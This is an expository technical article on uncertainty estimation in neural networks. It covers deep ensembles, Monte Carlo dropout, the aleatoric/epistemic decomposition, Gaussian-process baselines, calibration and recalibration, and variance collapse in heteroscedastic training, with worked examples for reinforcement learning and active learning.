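# Whether deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout give uncertainty good enough to guide learning

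## Predictive variance and how learning algorithms use it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training fits to examples. In its simplest form it returns one number per input, such as a price or the torque to apply at a robot's joint, with no indication of how far off that number may be. Predictive variance, the spread a model assigns to its prediction at a given input, provides that indication. A learning algorithm can use it by gathering data where the variance is high or relying on predictions where it is low. Researchers usually obtain the variance by training several networks and comparing their predictions (a deep ensemble) or by running one network many times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Errors in the variance matter more when an algorithm acts on it than when a person reads it off a chart, because the algorithm then collects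 the wrong data or copies the wrong behaviour, and trains on the result.

### Splitting the variance in two

A network can learn to output a variance directly. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the final layer two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which describe a bell curve over possible answers. Training raises the probability this curve gives to the observed answers, so σ² tends to grow where the answers scatter widely around the mean and shrink where they sit close to it. One such network can represent noise, but because it has only one mean, it cannot show whether another network that fits the data equally well would predict a different mean.

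Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and should shrink as data arrive. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with chess, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, and poker, which has a good deal of it.

Given a collection of plausible networks, indexed by their weights θ, the law of total variance separates the two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it in this form:

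$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_\theta\big[\sigma_\theta^2(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term averages the networks' variances, and the second measures how much their means differ. Suppose five networks give the following outputs at three inputs.

| Input | Five means | Variance output by each network | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
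|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

B and C have the same total variance. More data at B should bring the five means closer together, while more data at C would only confirm that the answers there are noisy. An algorithm that uses only the total variance cannot distinguish B from C.

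Depeweg and colleagues compared two rules for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs to have labelled next. Using a network with a probability distribution over its weights, they selected new points either by total uncertainty or by the epistemic part alone. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which splits into parts much as variance does. After 150 rounds, they scored each version by the log-probability it gave to held-out data, where higher is better. On a curve whose noise level varied from place to place, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and the total rule −1.92. The gap was wider on a simulated control problem with awkward noise, where the epistemic rule scored 1.18 and the total rule 0.57. The two rules tied on a third problem because total uncertainty rose and fell with the epistemic part.

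These were small problems, and the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less dependable than it looks in the algebra. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, since variability that counts as noise may become predictable if the model class or the input features change. In practice the two estimates also tend to move together. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whose aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which the epistemic estimate shrank as the model grew, even though data were still scarce.

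A more specific fault occurs in regression, the prediction of continuous quantities, when every network's mean is off by the same amount b. The squared errors then average σ² + b², and the variance output fits that sum. Because the networks agree with one another, the whole error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, produced this fault with a deep ensemble. Their target curve oscillated fast in a region with almost no noise, and the ensemble had not yet learned the oscillations. It gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, which would steer a data-gathering algorithm away from the region where more data was needed. The law of total variance still holds exactly for those networks, but its second term can't be read as a measure of missing knowledge, because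 disagreement between networks reflects only the errors they do not share.

### Where the collection of networks comes from

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training several networks, five by default, on the same full dataset, each with different random initial weights and a different ordering of the examples. They average the networks' means to get the prediction. Its variance is the spread of those means plus the average of the networks' own variances, as in the table.

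Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The method needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training while running the same input through the network many times. The predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus a constant for observation noise.

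Dropout therefore takes much less computation to train. But its thinned networks all come from the same network and may differ little, according to the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026). Separately trained networks can settle on quite different fits to the data, although an ensemble misses the variation around each fit. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles the gold standard among the methods they survey. Their rating mainly concerns classification and is based on how well methods detect unfamiliar inputs and on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A method could do well on both measures and still produce misleading variance for an algorithm that feeds it back into training.

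### The Gaussian process as a standard of comparison

To judge these variances it helps to have a model whose variance follows from an exact formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. The common squared exponential kernel makes them nearly equal at neighbouring inputs and nearly unrelated at distant ones. Conditioning on n observations y with noise variance σₙ² gives the posterior mean and variance at a new input x∗, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, write as

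$$\bar f(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, **k**∗ holds those between the new input and each observed one, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is the prior term minus the reduction due to the data. This reduction is never negative, so data can never raise the variance above its prior level, as Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*. The formula covers epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function itself. The predictive variance for a new noisy observation also includes σₙ².

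With a prior variance of 1, a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1 (roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably), and a single observation with noise variance 0.1, the variance at the observed input is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. It is 0.67 one unit away and almost 1 three units away. The variance therefore returns to its prior value at inputs far from the training data.

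*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a central paper on this subject, uses a Gaussian process to imitate an expert, but its covariance formula has a misprint, with a plus instead of a minus before the second term. With a plus, the variance in the example would be 1.91 at the observation and would fall to 1 far away, so the model would be least certain where it had data. The paper's plots show the opposite, with small variance near the expert's trajectories and large variance elsewhere.

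A Gaussian process's variance still has limits as a measure of uncertainty. Its formula does not contain the observed values **y**, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends on where the observations lie, not on how surprising their values are. The kernel also has to suit the problem. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a process with a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fitted it with the wrong length-scales. With a length-scale of 0.3, the error bars grew rapidly just beyond each data point. With a length-scale of 3, most of the variation was fitted as noise, at a level of 0.89. Some kernels return the variance to a preset level away from the data, but under a linear model it keeps growing with the size of the input. Exact computation time also grows with the cube of the number of observations, which is one reason people use neural networks instead.

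### Four uses, and what an error costs in each

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A value function gives the expected total future reward from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, usually with later rewards discounted. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to an expert's recorded states and actions by supervised learning, without rewards.

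*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and its loss. This rule is useful here because reinforcement learning uses variance in at least four places, and the same error causes different problems in each.

One use of predictive variance is as an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states where the agent has something to learn. In a small world, the algorithm can count visits and favour the least-visited states. Lockwood and Si describe substitutes for counting in larger worlds. In random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, which is fixed and random. The first network's error serves as the bonus because it is large in states the network has seldom trained on. The disagreement of an ensemble can also serve as the bonus. If the variance is too high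 somewhere, and especially if it includes noise, the agent keeps returning to states where it has nothing left to learn. If the variance is too low, the agent stays away, and the error tends to persist because the agent collects no data there to correct it.

An algorithm can also use the variance through Thompson sampling, in which it draws one plausible value function at random, acts as though that one were correct, and later draws again. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this with neural networks, either picking one ensemble member at random or making a single pass with dropout switched on. Some methods instead sample a whole model of the environment. Suppose the agent has established that one action is worth 1, and its estimate for a rival action is 0.5 with a standard deviation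 of 0.5. A random draw then puts the rival ahead about one time in six, so the agent tries it that often. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about three in ten million, and the agent would almost never try the rival even if it were really worth 2. If the standard deviation instead stays at 0.5 after a thousand trials have shown that the rival really is worth 0.5, the agent keeps wasting about one action in six on it.

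Variance can also be used to discourage uncertain actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test new actions. Picking the action with the highest estimated value then favours overestimated actions, because the largest of many noisy estimates is on average too large. Among 100 untested actions that are all worth 0, with estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 2.5. A common remedy is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate. Subtracting twice the standard deviation lowers the best-looking untested action to 0.5, below a familiar action with a well-established value of 1. But if the standard deviation for the untested actions is underestimated at 0.1, the best-looking one still scores 2.3 and the agent chooses a worthless action. If the standard deviation for the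 familiar action is wrongly estimated at 1, its score falls to −1 and the agent rejects the only good action. For learning with a model of the environment, Depeweg and colleagues propose a version in which a human expert sets separate weights for the risk from model error and the risk from noise.

Rudner and colleagues study the fourth use. Their agent explores for itself but is penalised for departing from a reference policy, which is trained on expert demonstrations by behavioural cloning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the agent's policy to the reference policy, and it penalises a given departure more heavily in states where the reference policy's variance is smaller. In states the demonstrations cover, the variance should be small. If it is too large, it wastes the demonstrations and leaves the agent to rediscover the expert's behaviour by trial and error. In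 states the demonstrations don't cover, the danger is a variance that is too small, because the reference policy's mean action there is an extrapolation that no demonstration supports, and the penalty pulls the agent toward it as firmly as toward the expert's own actions.

A bonus or a sampling scheme needs only the epistemic part of the variance. The weight on a reference policy should reflect both the epistemic and aleatoric parts, because an expert who acts differently on different occasions in the same state gives the agent legitimate room to differ too. A network that learns only how much the expert varied can therefore have the right variance in every demonstrated state but no sound basis for its variance in other states.

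## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Calibration is a property of many predictions together, because a single error cannot show whether the predicted variance was right. In regression, it means that 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time, and that the same holds at every other level. A model can be calibrated even if its uncertainty estimates don't indicate where a learning algorithm lacks data.

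### Coverage, sharpness and scoring rules

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define calibration through quantiles. For each input the model outputs a cumulative distribution F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. The model is calibrated if

$$P\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

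If a model is calibrated, 5% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 5% quantile and 5% above the predicted 95% quantile, which leaves 90% between them. The share of outcomes that fall inside an interval is its coverage. If 90% intervals cover only 70% of outcomes, the model is overconfident, and if they cover 99%, it is underconfident. Calibration averages over inputs as well as outcomes, so errors at some inputs can offset errors at others.

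A model can be calibrated without using its input. If it predicts the same price distribution for every house in a city, taken from all the city's sales, its 90% range will contain 90% of prices but be useless to a buyer. Forecasters therefore also want narrow predicted distributions, a property called sharpness. Kuleshov and colleagues measure it by the average predicted variance. Sharpness is useful only alongside calibration, because shrinking any model's variances makes it sharper.

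A proper scoring rule rewards both. It scores a predicted distribution against the outcome, and a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true distribution, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines it. Squared error does not qualify because it ignores the predicted variance. The log-probability of the outcome does. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², the negative log-probability amounts, apart from constants, to

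$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where lower is better. A smaller variance lowers the first term but makes any given error cost more in the second. If the squared errors average v, the expected score is lowest at σ² = v.

Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022) explain in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* that every proper score splits into two parts. The calibration loss measures how far each forecast is from the actual distribution of outcomes when that forecast is given. The refinement loss is the loss that would remain if every forecast were replaced by that distribution, and it is large when the model gives the same forecast to inputs whose outcomes are distributed differently.

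### Calibration on average and at each input

Suppose a model has plenty of data on half of its inputs and little on the other half. Its errors follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation 1 in the well-covered half and 3 in the sparse half, so the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The table compares three sets of predicted standard deviations: the correct values, a constant √5 ≈ 2.24 for all inputs, and the correct values swapped between the two halves.

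| | Correct (1 and 3) | Constant (2.24) | Reversed (3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted variance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, all inputs | 95% | 93% | 74% |
| Coverage in the well-covered half | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Coverage in the sparse half | 95% | 86% | 49% |
| Mean of squared error ÷ predicted variance | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 2.10 | 2.61 | 5.65 |

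All three predictions have a mean variance equal to the average squared error, so they all pass a test that compares only those two numbers. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that this test ignores which error belongs to which variance. He recommends dividing each squared error by its own predicted variance before averaging, which should give 1. The reversed prediction fails this test badly, but the constant one passes exactly. Its 93% coverage would not reveal the problem on a small test set either, since with 100 test points chance moves the coverage by about two percentage points. Yet the constant prediction gives a learner no information about where its errors are likely to be large. Its intervals are too wide in one half and too narrow in the other, and the two faults nearly cancel.

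Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed a stricter definition, under which the squared error should average σ² across all inputs to which a model assigns variance σ². The reversed prediction fails, because the squared errors average 1 where the predicted variance is 9. The constant prediction passes again, because its single variance is right on average. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary, as a fraction of their mean. This fraction is 0 for the constant prediction but 0.5 for both the correct and reversed predictions, so it is useful only in combination with the calibration test.

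A tester can detect the constant prediction directly only by grouping the inputs by something other than the predicted variance. Pernot calls calibration within such groups adaptivity, and he tested it on a model that predicts the energies of 13,885 small molecules. The model was well calibrated on average, with a mean squared ratio of 0.96, but when he sorted the molecules by mass, its uncertainties were probably too large for the lighter ones and slightly too small for the heavier ones. Calibration was good where the data were dense and worse at the margins. This kind of test finds faults only along the features the tester chooses to group by, and each group must contain enough examples to measure. No finite dataset can establish calibration at every input.

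Calibration is harder to check on inputs unlike the training data, because a test set drawn like the training set contains few or none of them. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, built test sets that include such inputs. In one, a network trained to count cells in microscope images showing 50 to 150 cells is tested on images showing 1 to 200. In another, a network estimates wealth from satellite images of African countries that were absent from training. The ten methods they compared, including ensembles, were well calibrated when test and training images came from the same source, but all of them became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

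### Recalibration after training

If a trained model's intervals have the wrong coverage, they can be corrected without retraining the model. Kuleshov and colleagues do this with a calibration set of examples with known outcomes, ideally separate from the training data.

1. For each example, compute the predicted probability F(y) of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred.
2. For each level p, count the fraction of examples whose F(y) is at most p. In a calibrated model this fraction is p.
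3. Fit a curve R that never decreases, taking each predicted level to the observed fraction.
4. For every new input, replace the prediction F(y) with R(F(y)).

Suppose only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below a model's 95% quantile. Recalibration relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile and uses a higher value as the new 95% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues tried this on eight small datasets with a network that used Monte Carlo dropout. On all eight, recalibration reduced the network's calibration error to below that of a deep ensemble without recalibration. On a dataset of car fuel economy, for instance, the network's error fell from 0.102 to 0.021, while the ensemble's was 0.087.

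These are large gains in average coverage, but they do not make the variance more informative. For a Gaussian prediction, the recalibrated quantile at level p is

$$\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}\big(R^{-1}(p)\big)$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Everything after σ(x) is the same for every input. If the model gave one input a larger standard deviation than another before recalibration, it still gets the wider interval afterwards.

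The reversed prediction from the table gives 95% intervals of ±1.96 predicted standard deviations, but these cover only 74% of outcomes. Recalibration raises the multiplier to 4.93, which brings overall coverage to exactly 95%. In the sparse half, where the predicted standard deviation is 1, the interval becomes ±4.93 and covers 90% of outcomes. In the well-covered half, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, it becomes ±14.8 and covers practically all of them. The intervals are still three times wider in the half where errors are three times smaller. Recalibrating the constant prediction gives an interval of ±4.93 everywhere, also with 95% coverage. The correct, constant and reversed predictions now all pass a coverage test and differ only in sharpness, with average half-widths of 3.9, 4.9 and 9.9 respectively.

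Levi and colleagues tested the extreme case of recalibrating variances that contained no information. They generated data whose noise varied with the input, gave each example a random predicted standard deviation between 1 and 10, and recalibrated with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, using 6,000 separate examples. The result was almost perfectly calibrated by the quantile definition, although the predicted and true standard deviations were unrelated. They also constructed a case in which random predictions are exactly calibrated without recalibration, so the fault lies in the definition.

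When the variances are already informative, recalibration is useful and can be very simple. Levi and colleagues took a network that locates objects in road scenes and multiplied all its standard deviations by one factor, which they fitted using the log score. The factor was between 1.1 and 1.2. For an object's vertical position, this scaling reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error from 25.4% to 4.7%, while the more elaborate method of Kuleshov and colleagues reduced it to 3.9%.

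A more flexible map can correct some errors in how predictions rank uncertainty. Kuleshov and Deshpande learn what outcomes follow each kind of forecast, so their correction can depend on the forecast itself, for instance on its variance. Applied to the reversed prediction, this method would learn that errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the model predicts 3, and of 3 when it predicts 1, and would swap the two predictions. This works because the reversed prediction still separates the two halves, so its whole excess in log score over the correct prediction is calibration loss. The constant prediction scores better than the reversed one, but most of its excess is refinement loss, because it gives both halves the same forecast and a correction based on the forecast alone can't separate them.

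The same limit applies to inputs unlike the calibration data. Suppose predictions with a standard deviation of 1 are well calibrated on the calibration set, and the model then predicts a standard deviation of 1 for an unfamiliar input where it is badly wrong. Recalibration that uses only the forecast treats this input like the familiar ones and leaves the prediction unchanged. The guarantee from Kuleshov and colleagues requires enough independent examples from the same distribution as future inputs, and they note that a shift in the data can make the recalibrated estimates worse.

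Conformal prediction has a similar limit. In its basic form it takes the absolute errors on a calibration set, finds the value that 90% of them do not exceed, and uses that value as the half-width of every later interval. This guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That condition failed in the shifted tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, and the conformal intervals became overconfident along with those of the other methods. A reinforcement learning agent tends to break the same condition itself, because each change in its policy changes which states it visits.

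### What a learner needs besides calibration

To guide a learning algorithm, the variance should also fall as relevant evidence accumulates, rise away from the training data, and rank inputs correctly, with higher values where the model has learned less.

A coverage test can miss a failure of the first demand. Suppose an agent has tried an action 10,000 times, and the reward varies with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's uncertainty about the average reward should now have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the model's estimate is still 0.1, the total predicted variance for the next reward is 1.01 instead of 1.0001, and a 95% interval covers 95.1% of rewards. No ordinary test would detect the error, even though the epistemic standard deviation, which Thompson sampling relies on, is ten times too large.

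Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, formally require that adding training data never raise epistemic uncertainty at any input. Their motivation is active learning, where an input that was not worth labelling at one stage should not become worth labelling merely because the model has since learned more. This is too strict as a rule for every dataset, since a surprising observation can reasonably make a model less sure. Fellaji and colleagues prove a weaker version, that exact Bayesian inference lowers epistemic uncertainty on average over the new data that the model expects.

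They also tested deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and found that uncertainty mostly fell with more data, with some blatant exceptions. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. On CIFAR10, a collection of more varied photographs, the estimates did not fall steadily, and large networks trained on few examples had low uncertainty when it should have been highest.

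The second demand is that epistemic uncertainty be higher outside the training set than inside it, which Valdenegro-Toro lists among the basic expectations. He also notes that epistemic uncertainty has no ground-truth labels. A tester can estimate noise by measuring the same thing repeatedly, but cannot measure how much epistemic uncertainty a model should have. Fellaji and colleagues explain that the right amount depends on the prior, the assumptions made before seeing data, so they check the direction in which uncertainty moves and do not propose a numerical score for its size.

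Ranking is easier to test. Valdenegro-Toro describes a check that discards the predictions with the highest stated uncertainty and measures the error of the rest. In the two-region example, discarding half the inputs lowers the average squared error from 5 to 1 if the stated uncertainties are correct, and raises it to 9 if they are reversed. If they are constant, they give no basis for choosing which inputs to discard, so the error stays at 5 on average. Dividing every correct standard deviation by ten would ruin the coverage but leave the result unchanged, because the check uses only the order of the uncertainties. The check also cannot separate ignorance from noise, since either can produce large errors.

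How much each fault matters depends on how the uncertainty is used. An algorithm that collects data where the variance is highest only needs the variances to be ranked correctly. The scale must also be right for an algorithm that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from an estimated value, and for a KL penalty, which divides the squared distance between the two policies' mean actions by the reference policy's variance.

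Calling a model "calibrated" does not show which of these properties it has. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in the strict sense for agents that learn to predict the results of their actions, and adds a recalibration step to their training. When a calibrated model gives a transition between states a probability of 0.8, the transition should occur about 80% of the time. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the right expected value for any function of the outcome, on average over inputs. But a model that ignores the input and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes also satisfies this result, and it could not help an agent choose between two actions. They acknowledge that calibration without sharpness is not enough.

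Papers on reinforcement learning often use "well-calibrated" to mean only that the variance rises off-data. Rudner and colleagues do this when they compare a Gaussian process with a neural network on a task in which a robot hand opens a door. They call the Gaussian process well-calibrated because its variance rises away from the expert's trajectories, and the network poorly calibrated because its variance collapses to almost zero there. This difference matters for a KL penalty, but it concerns the shape of the variance, not the frequency of errors. Multiplying every variance of the Gaussian process by 100 would keep the same shape but make the intervals ten times wider. Measuring coverage off-data would require the expert to act in states that the demonstrations never reached.

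## How a network learns a variance and what a variance floor does

A network that outputs a mean and a variance learns both by minimising one loss, the negative log-likelihood of its training data. The members of a deep ensemble usually train this way, so a fault caused by the loss can appear in all of them. Training can drive the variance toward zero at the training points, or leave it high in regions the network has failed to fit. The loss does not directly constrain the variance away from the training data.

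### The Gaussian likelihood and its gradients

A Gaussian prediction with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) gives an observed answer y the probability density

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(x)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant leaves the loss for one example:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

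This is half the log score from the previous section. Gradient descent lowers the total loss over the training examples in small steps, whose direction and size depend on the derivatives with respect to the two outputs. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give these as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

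The loss's derivative with respect to the variance pulls σ² toward the typical squared error at similar inputs. Its derivative with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance, so an example has more influence when its predicted variance is small. This weighting is sensible if the variance reflects real noise, because precise measurements should count for more than noisy ones, but it does harm when the variance reflects something else.

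### Variance collapse at the training points

If a network has enough weights, its mean can pass exactly through a noisy training point. The squared error there is then zero, and the loss for that point is ½ log σ², which falls without limit as σ² shrinks. By comparison, the lowest possible loss is −1.8 for an error of 0.1 and −6.4 for an error of 0.001. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that a single point fitted exactly makes the whole loss unbounded. A better optimiser would not help, because shrinking the variance at that point does reduce the loss.

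Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* how large the effect can be. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, and chose when to stop training by the accuracy of its mean on held-out data. Its negative log-likelihood on test photographs was 27.4, which implies that the squared errors averaged roughly fifty times the predicted variance. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, lowered the score to 3.37. This suggests that the variances were wrong mainly in scale, and Jordahn and colleagues observed that collapsed variances often still ranked the examples correctly. On two tabular datasets the collapse was slight, probably because training stopped before the networks fitted their data exactly.

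Variance collapse can also destabilise the mean. *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2021) describes the variance as controlling the mean's learning rate, the size of its training steps. The mean's gradient is the error divided by σ², so an error of 0.001 gives a gradient of 0.001 when σ² is 1 but 1,000 when σ² is one millionth. The steps therefore grow as the fit improves, whereas gradient descent normally needs shrinking steps to settle.

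Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is a standard defence against overfitting. Wong-Toi and colleagues prove that the penalty must cover both the mean and the variance, since penalising only one leaves the loss unbounded. The strengths of the two penalties also matter. If the penalty on the mean is too strong, the mean flattens and the network treats the real pattern as noise, which it fits with the variance. If it is too weak, the mean runs through nearly every point. They found a sharp transition between these extremes, a fairly narrow range of good settings, and large differences between repeated runs.

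### Regions that stay badly fitted

Seitzer and colleagues showed a different failure on a sine curve. Their data were 1,000 evenly spaced points on 0.4 sin(2πx), for x from 0 to 12, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. The same network trained on the Gaussian loss still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million updates. None of the range of optimiser settings they tried brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable.

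Early in training, the network fits an almost straight line through the waves and raises its variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so the gradient does little to bend it. The network then begins to fit the waves at the left end. Its variance there falls toward the noise level of 0.0001, while in the unfitted part it stays near 0.08, the mean square of the wave. Because the gradient divides the error by the variance, each unit of error now has 800 times as much weight in the fitted part. A typical error is 0.28 in the unfitted part and 0.01 in the fitted part, but the larger error produces a gradient of only 3.5, compared with 100 for the smaller one. Further training therefore mostly improves the part that the network already fits well.

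Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often the network trains on each example. For the mean, using the Gaussian loss has the same effect as using squared error and drawing examples with probability proportional to 1/σ². Uniform sampling gives each of the 1,000 points a probability of 10⁻³, but in the badly fitted region the effective probability fell to about 10⁻⁵.

The true curve has a lower loss than the one the network found, so training failed to find the better solution. This failure also distorts the predicted variance, because the network models the waves it hasn't learned as noise. Jiménez and colleagues produced the same fault in a deep ensemble. In a simulated task where an agent slides an object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples with high predicted variance were the most important to learn, because they recorded non-trivial physical interactions.

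It is unclear how common this failure is. Jordahn and colleagues did not observe it in their experiments, where the ordinary Gaussian loss gave means about as accurate as the alternatives. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the mean had converged. Early stopping could explain some of the results on simulated robots from Seitzer and colleagues, who selected those models by validation likelihood. It cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, where training continued for ten million updates. The failure is most likely when noise is low and some regions are much harder to fit than others.

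### Why the variance off-data is an accident

The loss is computed only on the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the variance a network predicts at other inputs. That variance depends on how the weights fitted to the training examples extrapolate. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, with networks that predict the next state of a simulated robot. When their agent reached unfamiliar states, the predicted variance occasionally fell to zero or grew toward infinity.

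A network can easily predict extremely small or extremely large variances away from its training data. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance, log σ², and exponentiate it to guarantee a positive variance. If the hidden units are rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, log σ² eventually follows a straight line in any direction away from the data, so σ² grows or decays exponentially. Suppose the noise variance falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 1, where the data end. If the line continues, the predicted variance at x = 5 is 10⁻⁵. If the noise variance had instead risen from 0.1 to 1, the prediction at x = 5 would be 10,000. The training data provide equally little evidence about x = 5 in both cases, and the predictions differ only because of the trend in the noise. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel would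 return to its prior variance in both cases.

Stirn and Knowles tried to control the variance with a prior. They treated the precision, 1/σ², as uncertain and added a penalty when its predicted distribution departed from a chosen prior, which can prevent the variance from collapsing at the training points. In one test they trained on inputs between 0 and 10 and evaluated the variance from −4 to 14. Only two of their eight priors consistently gave variances above the true noise level outside the training range, and those two also overestimated the noise in parts of the training range. Stirn and Knowles had fitted one of the two to the true noise levels, which a user would not know. The penalty also applies only at training inputs, so even a high variance beyond them is an extrapolation.

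### Repairs to the training

Seitzer and colleagues propose a beta-weighted loss, which multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and with β = 1 the mean's gradient is the same as under squared error. The paper usually recommends β = 0.5, which divides errors by the standard deviation. This reduces the 800-fold difference in weight on the sine curve to 28-fold, and the network fitted the curve without difficulty. In the object-sliding task, the root mean squared error fell from 0.0192 with the ordinary loss to 0.0064, close to the 0.0068 from training on squared error alone. Test likelihood also improved on that task and on a harder one with a robot arm. Several methods based on Student's t-distribution, which has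 heavier tails, achieved higher likelihoods, but their means were generally less accurate.

The "faithful" loss goes further in protecting the mean. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) train the mean on squared error and the variance on the Gaussian loss, and stop the variance's gradients from changing any layers the two share. They prove that the mean then receives the same updates as it would in a network without a variance output. In one test, they placed 498 training points between 2.5 and 7.5 and added isolated points at 0.5 and 9.5. Under the ordinary loss, the network left a large error at 9.5 and compensated by predicting a high variance there. The faithful loss fitted both isolated points, as did the beta-weighted loss with β = 1. This matters for a learner that explores, because its first observation in a new region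 is an isolated point.

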